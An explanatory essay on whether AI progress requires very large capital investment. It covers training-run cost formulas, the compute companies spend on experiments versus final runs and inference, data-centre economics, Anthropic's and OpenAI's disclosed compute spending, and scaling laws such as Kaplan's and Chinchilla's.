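# Does AI progress require very large capital investment? Compute, algorithms and the case for new hardware

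## What exactly is in dispute?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on large numbers of specialised chips, and their makers use still more chips to develop them. Compute, the field's word for both this computing work and the chips that do it, is expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, an ongoing survey from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

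Many in the industry think advanced AI requires very large capital investment. Others think better methods could do the same work for far less money, and some blame the high cost on today's chips, which they consider the wrong kind of hardware for AI. Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because those who say AI "takes billions" and those who say it "takes millions" are often talking about different things.

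### Training, and the chips that do it

A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of them. It takes in text, split into short fragments called tokens, and predicts the next token. Training runs the calculation on an example, measures how far the prediction was from the right answer, works out which direction of change in each parameter would have reduced the error, and shifts every parameter slightly in that direction. This step is repeated an enormous number of times. Nobody writes in the rules of grammar or chemistry by hand. In later stages, the model attempts whole tasks and receives a grade, and training adjusts the parameters in much the same way.

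All this is arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of operations per second.) As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Training a network with 170 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

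Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the individual multiplications can be done at the same time. An accelerator is a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units working side by side, so it does this work much faster than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Google designs its own, the TPU. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), Nvidia's H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts. The most expensive component is the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the arithmetic units, which supplies them with numbers. Real computations run well below the chip's peak speed because the arithmetic units spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. Utilisation is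 the share of the peak speed that a computation achieves.

These quantities are enough to price a training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

The denominator is the number of operations that one chip actually performs in an hour. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. If it runs at 30 per cent utilisation and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 9.4 million chip-hours, or 39 days on 10,000 chips, and costs about $19 million.

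### Where the rest of the compute goes

Nineteen million dollars is a small amount compared with $10 billion a quarter. Newer models need larger training runs, which explains some of the gap. But the final training run (the computation that produces the model a company releases) is also a small part of the budget.

Before the final training run, researchers test ideas on small models, repeat the promising tests at larger sizes, generate artificial training data, and train whole models that are never released. Denain and Wu found that final runs took about 10 per cent of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. At MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares were about 23 and 12 per cent. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation than of the spending, because chips stand idle more during experiments, between runs and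 after failed jobs.

Inference comes after the final run and means running the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. A company trains a given model once but pays for inference at every request, and a request costs more when the model works longer on it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development and inference.

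### Owning chips and renting them

Most of a data centre's cost is upfront. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site in America, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, requires $38 billion of capital expenditure (capex). Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and substations. Running costs, including electricity, staff and maintenance, are $0.9 billion a year.

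To make the two comparable, Epoch AI spreads the capex over the life of each asset and adds the return that investors expect. Servers wear out or fall behind within a few years, so they have to earn back about 24 per cent of their price annually, compared with 13 per cent for buildings. By this method, the whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year, of which running costs make up roughly a tenth. The annual cost would be about $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years, and $7 billion if they last seven.

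OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do not pay this capex themselves. They largely rent their compute from cloud partners, which own virtually all the capacity the two companies use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Someone still has to put up the money for the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one deal in which investors, rather than Anthropic, provided the capital. They committed $34.5 billion in loans to a company that exists only for this transaction. That company buys racks of Google's TPUs, totaling more than a gigawatt, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments go to repay the lenders, and the chip designer Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss on most of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

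Renting makes a real difference to small customers. A university group can rent 64 chips for a week because many other customers share the cost of the data center. A company at the frontier needs far more chips than are idle anywhere, so someone has to raise the capital to build a data center for it.

### Doing more with the same chips

Better methods can substitute for more chips, up to a point. Researchers compare the two using algorithmic efficiency, which describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train networks to the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, the most efficient newer design reached that accuracy with one forty-fourth of AlexNet's training compute.

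Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Suppose a company had 1,000 chips last year. This year it has 10,000 of the same chips, and its researchers have found a method that reaches any given score with a third of the compute. Ten times as many chips and a method 3 times as efficient give the company 30 times the effective compute, so it would have needed 30,000 chips to do as well with last year's method. With only its original 1,000 chips, it would have needed a method 30 times as efficient as last year's to match that result.

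The multiplication assumes that a method which is 3 times as efficient in a small test is also 3 times as efficient in a very large run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why that assumption can fail. Some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning their advantage grows with compute. Such a method might save almost nothing on 100 chips and a great deal on 100,000, in which case it makes little sense to credit the gain to the idea or the money alone. The AlexNet figure is also limited because it measures the saving in matching an earlier result, which was not available to whoever achieved that result first.

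### Four costs that go by one name

The cost of advanced AI can mean the cost of reaching a capability first. A company that does this builds a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time. It pays for a final training run that uses the methods of the day, at the chip prices of the day. It also pays for all the experiments that failed, since nobody could tell beforehand which ones would.

Matching a capability a year or two later is different from reaching it first. According to Denain and Wu, a follower can learn from published ideas, rumours, the behaviour of the leader's model, and the knowledge that the capability is possible. A follower can also train its own model on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Meanwhile, methods keep improving for everyone. Researchers use the term "catch-up" for the fall in the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability.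 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast this happens.

Another question is how much it costs to discover new methods. A small experiment can show that an idea works years before anyone builds a giant system on it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now at the start-up Safe Superintelligence, made this point in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He said that no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used more than 64 GPUs.

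A brilliant discovery may reduce the cost of serving many users, but it does not remove it. In most software, an extra user costs the provider almost nothing. With AI, ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, as an expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Providers often have to spend this money early, too. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes laboratories buying capacity before they know how much demand there will be, which risks wasting money if they buy too much and frustrating customers if they buy too little.

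A hypothetical example shows how widely these figures can differ. A company called Alder spends $2 billion on a year of experiments and $200 million on the final training run of a model that can do something new, such as design working electrical circuits. One of the ideas that made the model possible came from a university group, which spent $20,000 on its first test of the idea. Eighteen months later, a second company, Birch, tries to match Alder's model. By then the best methods need a fifth of the compute and chip time costs half as much, so Birch spends $20 million on its final run, plus another $20 million on its own experiments. To serve 100 million users who each use a dollar's worth of compute a month, either company would need a further $1.2 billion a year.

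Alder's chief executive can truthfully say that circuit design cost billions, Birch's founder that it cost $40 million, and the professor that it cost $20,000. Each would mislead a listener who had one of the other costs in mind. In particular, Birch's $40 million is no guide to what Birch would have needed to spend in Alder's place eighteen months earlier, or to what either company will need to spend to build the next new thing.

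### Scale, ideas or hardware

One view is that scale drives progress. A network of suitable design improves with more parameters, data and compute, by amounts that researchers can predict fairly well from fitted formulas known as scaling laws. Sutskever, who doubts that scale is enough, explained that it appeals to companies because it offers "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas nobody can promise that a research team will find anything. People who hold this view accept that ideas matter, but think that large computers are needed to show which ideas work. Patel argued to Sutskever in the interview that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it at higher and higher levels of compute, and that a laboratory with fifty ideas and few chips may be unable to tell which is the next transformer. If this view is right, progress itself requires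 large investment, as serving customers does.

The opposing view is that progress depends mainly on new ideas. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks research is now due to lead again, though "with big computers". His main evidence is that a teenager has seen a tiny fraction of the text that goes into a language model, yet learns new things faster and more reliably. This suggests to him that some principle of learning is still missing. He grants that more compute helps in building the very best system, and The Decoder (2025) reports his later clarification that scaling will keep bringing improvements but "something important" will still be missing. A more modest form of the view doesn't depend on an undiscovered principle. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates advances that help only with large compute from those that help at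 any scale. In tests on small models, combining advances that help at any scale improved performance as much as using up to 3.5 times the compute. The paper concludes that hardware limits might slow progress but could not stop all of it.

Others question the hardware itself. Present accelerators store numbers in memory and do arithmetic elsewhere, and moving the numbers back and forth takes time and energy. Memory now makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI. Chip designers made considerable gains over the past decade by reducing numerical precision from 32 bits to 8 or 4, but Epoch AI sees little room to go further. A human brain, meanwhile, runs on about 20 watts. Critics conclude that the industry is investing heavily in a poor design. The more cautious want chips specialised for a narrower job, such as inference alone, while the bolder want machines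 that compute inside the memory itself, with light, or with continuously varying signals instead of ones and zeros. Critics can hold this view and still think that scale drives progress, since cheaper hardware would let the same money buy more computation.

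## How much does a frontier model cost today?

The final training run is the easiest part of the bill to estimate, because Denain and Wu's formula needs only four numbers. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, fifty times the low estimate for GPT-4o, on H100s that run at 35 per cent utilisation. The run takes

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.35 \times 3600} \approx 4.0 \times 10^{8}\ \text{chip-hours}$$

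At $2 an hour, 400 million chip-hours cost about $0.8 billion. With 100,000 chips, the run would last five and a half months. Buying those chips at the H100's release price would cost $3.4 billion, excluding servers, network equipment and buildings.

Utilisation and the rental price are both uncertain. Denain and Wu consider utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in ordinary training and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those ranges, the same run costs between $0.6 billion and $2.8 billion. Training at 8-bit rather than 16-bit precision raises the peak speed they assume by about half, which would reduce the $0.8 billion estimate to roughly $0.5 billion if utilisation stayed the same.

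Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts whole tasks and is graded, raises the cost. The model has to write out each attempt before it can be graded, and writing uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu put utilisation in this stage at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. On either range, an operation in this stage can easily cost several times as much as one in the first stage.

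For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimated the number of chips and training days instead of starting from a FLOP count, because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the computation. Its ranges are 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona), 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives a cost of about $0.5 billion. The low values give $0.13 billion and the high values $1.2 billion, though all three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

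### The trend since 2016

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) provides the best historical series. It estimates the cost of the final training runs of 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. This cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* starts with the purchase price of the chips, servers and network equipment. It assumes that this hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips come out, and charges each training run for the value lost during the run. It then adds the cost of electricity. On this basis, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train on hardware that cost $800 million to buy. The $40 million figure is reasonable for a company that had other uses for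 the chips afterwards, but a company without access to the chips could not have trained the model for that amount.

Cottier and colleagues also priced the runs at cloud rental rates. The growth rate was nearly the same, but the costs were about twice as high on average. They consider the rental figures overestimates, since developers usually own their hardware or rent it on private terms.

If the trend of 2.4-fold annual growth held, the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027, but growth seems to have slowed a little. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost over time in Epoch AI's database, using the same kind of estimate as Cottier and colleagues. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. That means it roughly doubled each year, whereas 2.4-fold annual growth would have taken it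 past $700 million. The database covers only some models, though, so a more expensive run could be missing.

Ten times GPT-4's $40 million is about $400 million. This is half the $800 million in the worked example, but that example uses rental prices, which tend to double the estimate, so the two figures agree well.

One reason for the slower growth is that OpenAI found other uses for its compute. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Final runs alone are therefore a misleading measure of how the cost of developing frontier models is changing.

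### Experiments, failures and salaries

Denain and Wu divide the cost of each company's final training runs by its total spending on research compute. They put the share at 10 per cent for OpenAI, 23 per cent for MiniMax and 12 per cent for Z.ai.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed the first figure when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu matched each year's spending with the models the company released over a period starting one quarter later, because they assumed that companies spend the money some months before releasing a model. They took the FLOP for each model from Epoch AI's database, or estimated it where the company had disclosed too little, and applied the cost formula. To see how much the result could vary, they repeated the calculation 50,000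 times, drawing the utilisation, the rental price and any missing FLOP counts at random from plausible ranges each time.

Estimates of the share spent on final runs are quite uncertain. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's training total comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers MiniMax's share to 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6 to 24, but this is probably too low because the research total still includes the work that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed spending covers only compute bought from other companies and its real research total was probably larger.

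The OpenAI estimate is based on documents the company showed investors in September 2024, when figures for the last quarter of the year were still projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and counted $2 billion. If it had counted only $1 billion, the share of final runs would have been about 12 per cent instead of 10. The final run would be the larger part of the spending at any of these companies only if the estimate contained several errors, all in the same direction.

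If followers can skip many of the leader's experiments, they should spend a larger share of their budgets on final training runs. Denain and Wu checked whether they do. MiniMax fits the prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

If OpenAI's 2024 proportion still holds, a company that spends $0.8 billion on a final run spends around $8 billion on total research compute. The cost of under $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for one of its models also covered only the final run.

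Cottier and colleagues broke down the cost of the whole development of four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3). Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost if their shares in the company are included, and 19 to 33 per cent if they are not. Energy accounted for 2 to 6 per cent, and hardware for nearly all the rest.

The staff share is probably lower now. Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Denain and Wu's shares imply a multiple of roughly 4 to 10, although theirs covers all of a company's research, not just one model. In more recent accounts that Epoch AI compiled, staff made up 15 per cent of all expenses at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai. At Anthropic in 2025, all expenses other than compute, including staff, came to about 30 per cent.

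### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is much better evidence of what a frontier company spends than the leaks and guesses outsiders had to rely on until recently. The company filed it on October 26, before a planned public sale of shares, and added third-quarter results in an amendment on November 2. The accounts for 2026 are unaudited.

Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023. For 2025, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a website's account of leaked drafts, gives $7.3 billion. It is a weak source, but the number is plausible. Epoch AI estimated about $6.8 billion from press reports that preceded the filing, with $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the amended filing, gives $4.4 billion for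 the first nine months of 2025, and spending was rising fast. It reached $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third quarter alone.

Part of that last jump reflects higher prices rather than more computing. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute under short-term contracts, for which it pays "significantly more" than under its multi-year ones. The company usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, but this time customers wanted more than it had booked. Multiplying the quarter's figure by four gives an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, but the same capacity would cost less under long contracts.

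Anthropic pools its compute and does not publish how much goes to customers and how much to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates limits on the split from the company's accounts. The most Anthropic could have spent on compute for paying customers is its cost of revenue, which is what it costs to run Claude for them. Subtracting that and an allowance for free users from total compute spending gives the least it could have spent on training, research and its own use of its models.

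| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access, at most (estimate) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

At least two-thirds of the compute in the first half of 2026 was therefore used for something other than serving customers. A year earlier, the minimum was about half. The cost of serving customers slightly more than doubled while revenue grew fourteenfold, so Anthropic was earning much more from each dollar it spent on serving them.

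The $5.93 billion for half a year can also be used to check the earlier estimate. It comes to about $12 billion a year, somewhat above the $8 billion that OpenAI's old proportion implies for a company with a $0.8 billion final run. The prospectus doesn't give the cost of any single Claude model, but we would expect a research budget of this size if final runs cost about a billion dollars and the rest is spent working out what to put in them.

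### Commitments are not a year's spending

The largest figures reported for Anthropic are commitments spread over many years, not annual budgets. Freedom Bunker puts the compute commitments in a September draft of the prospectus at $518 billion. The November amendment gives a higher total and a timetable. Sacra reports $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. About $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

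Even spread out like this, payments after the first year would average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, roughly three times the current rate. The total also excludes some deals that have no fixed dollar amount. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic plans to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on further Google chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD under these deals.

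Anthropic can leave some of its contracts much more easily than others. Tom's Hardware lists the terms of each, and the largest are these, with the Google figure as the amendment revised it:

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five years from each delivery | Only on default |
| Google | About $121 billion | 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
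| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | 2033 | Only if Microsoft breaks the contract or fails to deliver |

Anthropic must make minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their computing capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. These commitments let a supplier build a data centre with some confidence that it will be paid.

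### OpenAI's bill

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but the journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13 billion and costs of $34 billion that year. TechSpot reports that research and development spending rose from $7.8 billion in 2024 to $19.2 billion in 2025, and the cost of revenue from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion.

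Those research figures include salaries, so they overstate spending on compute. Payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier, are a better guide. They made up $10.6 billion of the research spending and, by Cape Fear Advisors' account, about 81 per cent of the cost of revenue, or roughly $6 billion. The total is nearly $17 billion, though some of it may have paid for things other than compute, and it excludes payments to OpenAI's other suppliers.

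OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That would be three times what it paid Microsoft the year before, which matches Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, from a lower base.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. The capital spending of the big cloud companies is therefore a poor measure of what frontier models cost. Adding that spending to the laboratories' bills would also count some costs twice, since much of the rent that OpenAI and Anthropic pay goes towards the same chips and buildings.

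### What a gigawatt costs

Large AI companies now order capacity by the gigawatt, and estimates of the price per gigawatt vary. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion for a typical American site, down from its earlier estimate of $44 billion, which included $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated about $35 billion, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, gave $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein says Nvidia's figure was higher probably because the company was looking ahead to later, more expensive generations of chips.

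The $38 billion comes from Epoch AI's model of a typical site, which assumes that the site uses one kind of Nvidia server throughout and draws all its power from the grid at 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. Given the model's other assumptions about how hard the servers work and how much power the cooling takes, electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year. Free electricity would take only about 7 per cent off the site's annual cost of $8.5 billion.

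At that annual cost per gigawatt, Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending would pay for roughly four to five gigawatts. The company probably rents much less, because its suppliers charge more than their costs and its short-term compute is expensive.

### Is the money for customers or for progress?

A reasonable objection is that much of this spending goes to serving customers and has little to do with progress. A company with a billion users needs a lot of chips even if it never trains another model.

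The objection does not hold for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Excluding all spending on paying and non-paying customers, the company still spent at least $5.9 billion in those six months, up about fivefold from at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025.

The split between research and inference spending is less clear for OpenAI. In 2024 it spent about $5 billion on research compute and about $2 billion on inference. Judging by its payments to Microsoft, it still spent more on research in 2025, $10.6 billion against roughly $6 billion for inference, but Epoch AI estimates a roughly equal split for that year. Free users may account for the difference. Tom's Hardware estimates free use of Claude separately from Anthropic's cost of revenue, and if OpenAI's accounts also put free use under another heading, its cost of revenue would exclude much of its inference spending. Even if the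 split was equal, OpenAI spent many billions of dollars on research compute.

The objection is stronger for the latest quarter and the long contracts. Anthropic bought the expensive short-term compute because customer demand had exceeded its capacity, so research's two-thirds share in the first half of the year may not have lasted into the third quarter. The hundreds of billions in commitments are largely a bet on sales. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* points out that Anthropic made them expecting continued growth, and that its annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that if a company buys compute for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". It would therefore be wrong to cite the $895 billion as the price of developing better AI.

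What counts as research is also unclear. Tom's Hardware's minimum figure for research includes the compute that Anthropic's staff use to work with Claude. Some of that use is presumably ordinary office work, but some is plainly research. Rijo reports a new warning in the amended filing that AI may soon "dramatically" speed up Anthropic's progress. If that happens, running finished models will become one of the main costs of building the next ones, and research will be even harder to separate from other spending in the accounts.

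Spending on research and spending on serving customers are also linked. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool, so chips rented to serve customers can run experiments when demand is low. Revenue from customers also helps pay for the research. A lab without customers would not have to pay to serve them, but it would have to raise its whole research budget from investors.

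## How much better do models get with more computing power?

How much this research spending achieves depends on how much a model improves when its makers use more compute. Researchers argued about this long before spending was so high.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods with human knowledge built in. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a strong player's understanding of the game. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, relied instead on searching about 200 million positions a second. Go researchers also began by using human knowledge to avoid search, but the programs that finally beat the best players, about twenty years after Deep Blue, combined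 search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, though they needed far more computation.

Sutton argues that building knowledge into a system helps straight away, but the gains level off while computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more computation will overtake those designed for today's computers. This argument depends on falling prices and doesn't by itself support spending more each year. Much of the recent growth in compute came from larger budgets, and Sutton's examples provide little evidence about the effect of those.

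Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton's examples hide a great deal of human ingenuity. People designed the image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and assembled and labelled the training data. Brooks wanted solutions to be compared by their total cost, including this human work and the electricity, and he doubted that chips would keep getting cheaper as fast as before. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) interprets Brooks as arguing that search and learning never succeeded on their own.

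Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made a different objection in *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* (2019). He thought Sutton had left out data, and that compute replaces human knowledge only where data is plentiful. A Go program can generate any number of games because the rules are a perfect simulator. A self-driving car encounters some dangerous situations so rarely that it may never collect enough examples, so its designers have to build in their own knowledge of the world.

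When Sutton spoke to Patel in September 2025, he was unsure whether language models were an example of the bitter lesson, though they seem to be the best case for it yet. They use enormous amounts of computation, but also enormous amounts of human knowledge in the form of text. Sutton said they imitate what people say, have no goal in the outside world, and can't learn from the results of their actions. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

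### From a trend to a formula

A company can't work out from any of this how much a model would improve with ten times the compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI set out to measure that in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using a model's loss as their measure. Before each token of a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over the text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

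Kaplan and colleagues trained many models, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on different amounts of text. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Here *C* is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 per cent. This relationship was remarkably regular, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off.

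The paper also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much text. Developers therefore built very large models and trained them on relatively little text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens rather than 300 billion. It scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent.

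Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the schedule by which Kaplan's team had lowered the size of the training steps. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the disagreement in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found other causes, among them settings that suited some model sizes better than others. Scaling laws describe well-tuned runs, and tuning gets harder at sizes nobody has tried. Beren (2026) writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that larger models with more compute do get better, but less easily than people now assume.

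### How much compute halves the error?

The Chinchilla paper fitted this formula to its results:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. Together they make up the reducible error.

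In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data for about 240 of the models from a published graph and found that the original paper's constants fitted it poorly. Their own constants also agree better with that paper's advice to increase model size and training data in equal proportion.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
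| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

To work out what halving the reducible error costs, start with the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, which makes *C* = 6*ND*. For a fixed *C*, making the model 1 per cent larger means using about 1 per cent less data. In the best division of the budget, such a swap changes nothing, which requires

$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

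The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, and halving their sum means halving each. The first halves when *N* grows by a factor of 2<sup>1/α</sup>, and the second when *D* grows by 2<sup>1/β</sup>. Compute is proportional to the product of *N* and *D*, so it has to grow by

$$2^{1/\alpha + 1/\beta}$$

With the original constants, the model must be 7.7 times as large and the data 11.9 times as large, which takes 91 times the compute. With the refitted constants, the factors are 7.3 and 6.7, which takes 49 times the compute. Each original exponent is within about a quarter of its refitted value, but the two compute estimates differ by almost a factor of two, so long extrapolations from these formulas deserve some caution.

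Halving the reducible error left after a $0.8 billion run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would cost about $39 billion on the refitted constants and $73 billion on the original ones, assuming the same methods and chip prices. On the refitted constants, the best use of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is to train a model of about 2.3 trillion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, and halving the error would raise the data needed to about 240 trillion tokens. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that all public human text comes to roughly 300 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be three times higher or lower.

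### Why small improvements in loss matter

The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.86 for a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, about 850 times as much compute. It seems absurd to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to reduce the loss by less than 6 per cent.

Most of the 1.97, however, is the floor *E*, which no model can get below. The part that can be reduced falls from 0.157 to 0.047, a drop of 70 per cent.

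The average loss can also hide a large improvement on a few tokens. Even a weak model can predict most tokens, such as the end of a common word. Suppose that one token in 500 is the answer to a reasoning problem, and that a better model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 per cent to 90 per cent. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.009, which is less than half of 1 per cent of the total loss.

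Long tasks magnify small gains in accuracy further. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will finish a task of 100 steps without an error 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it will do so 90 per cent of the time.

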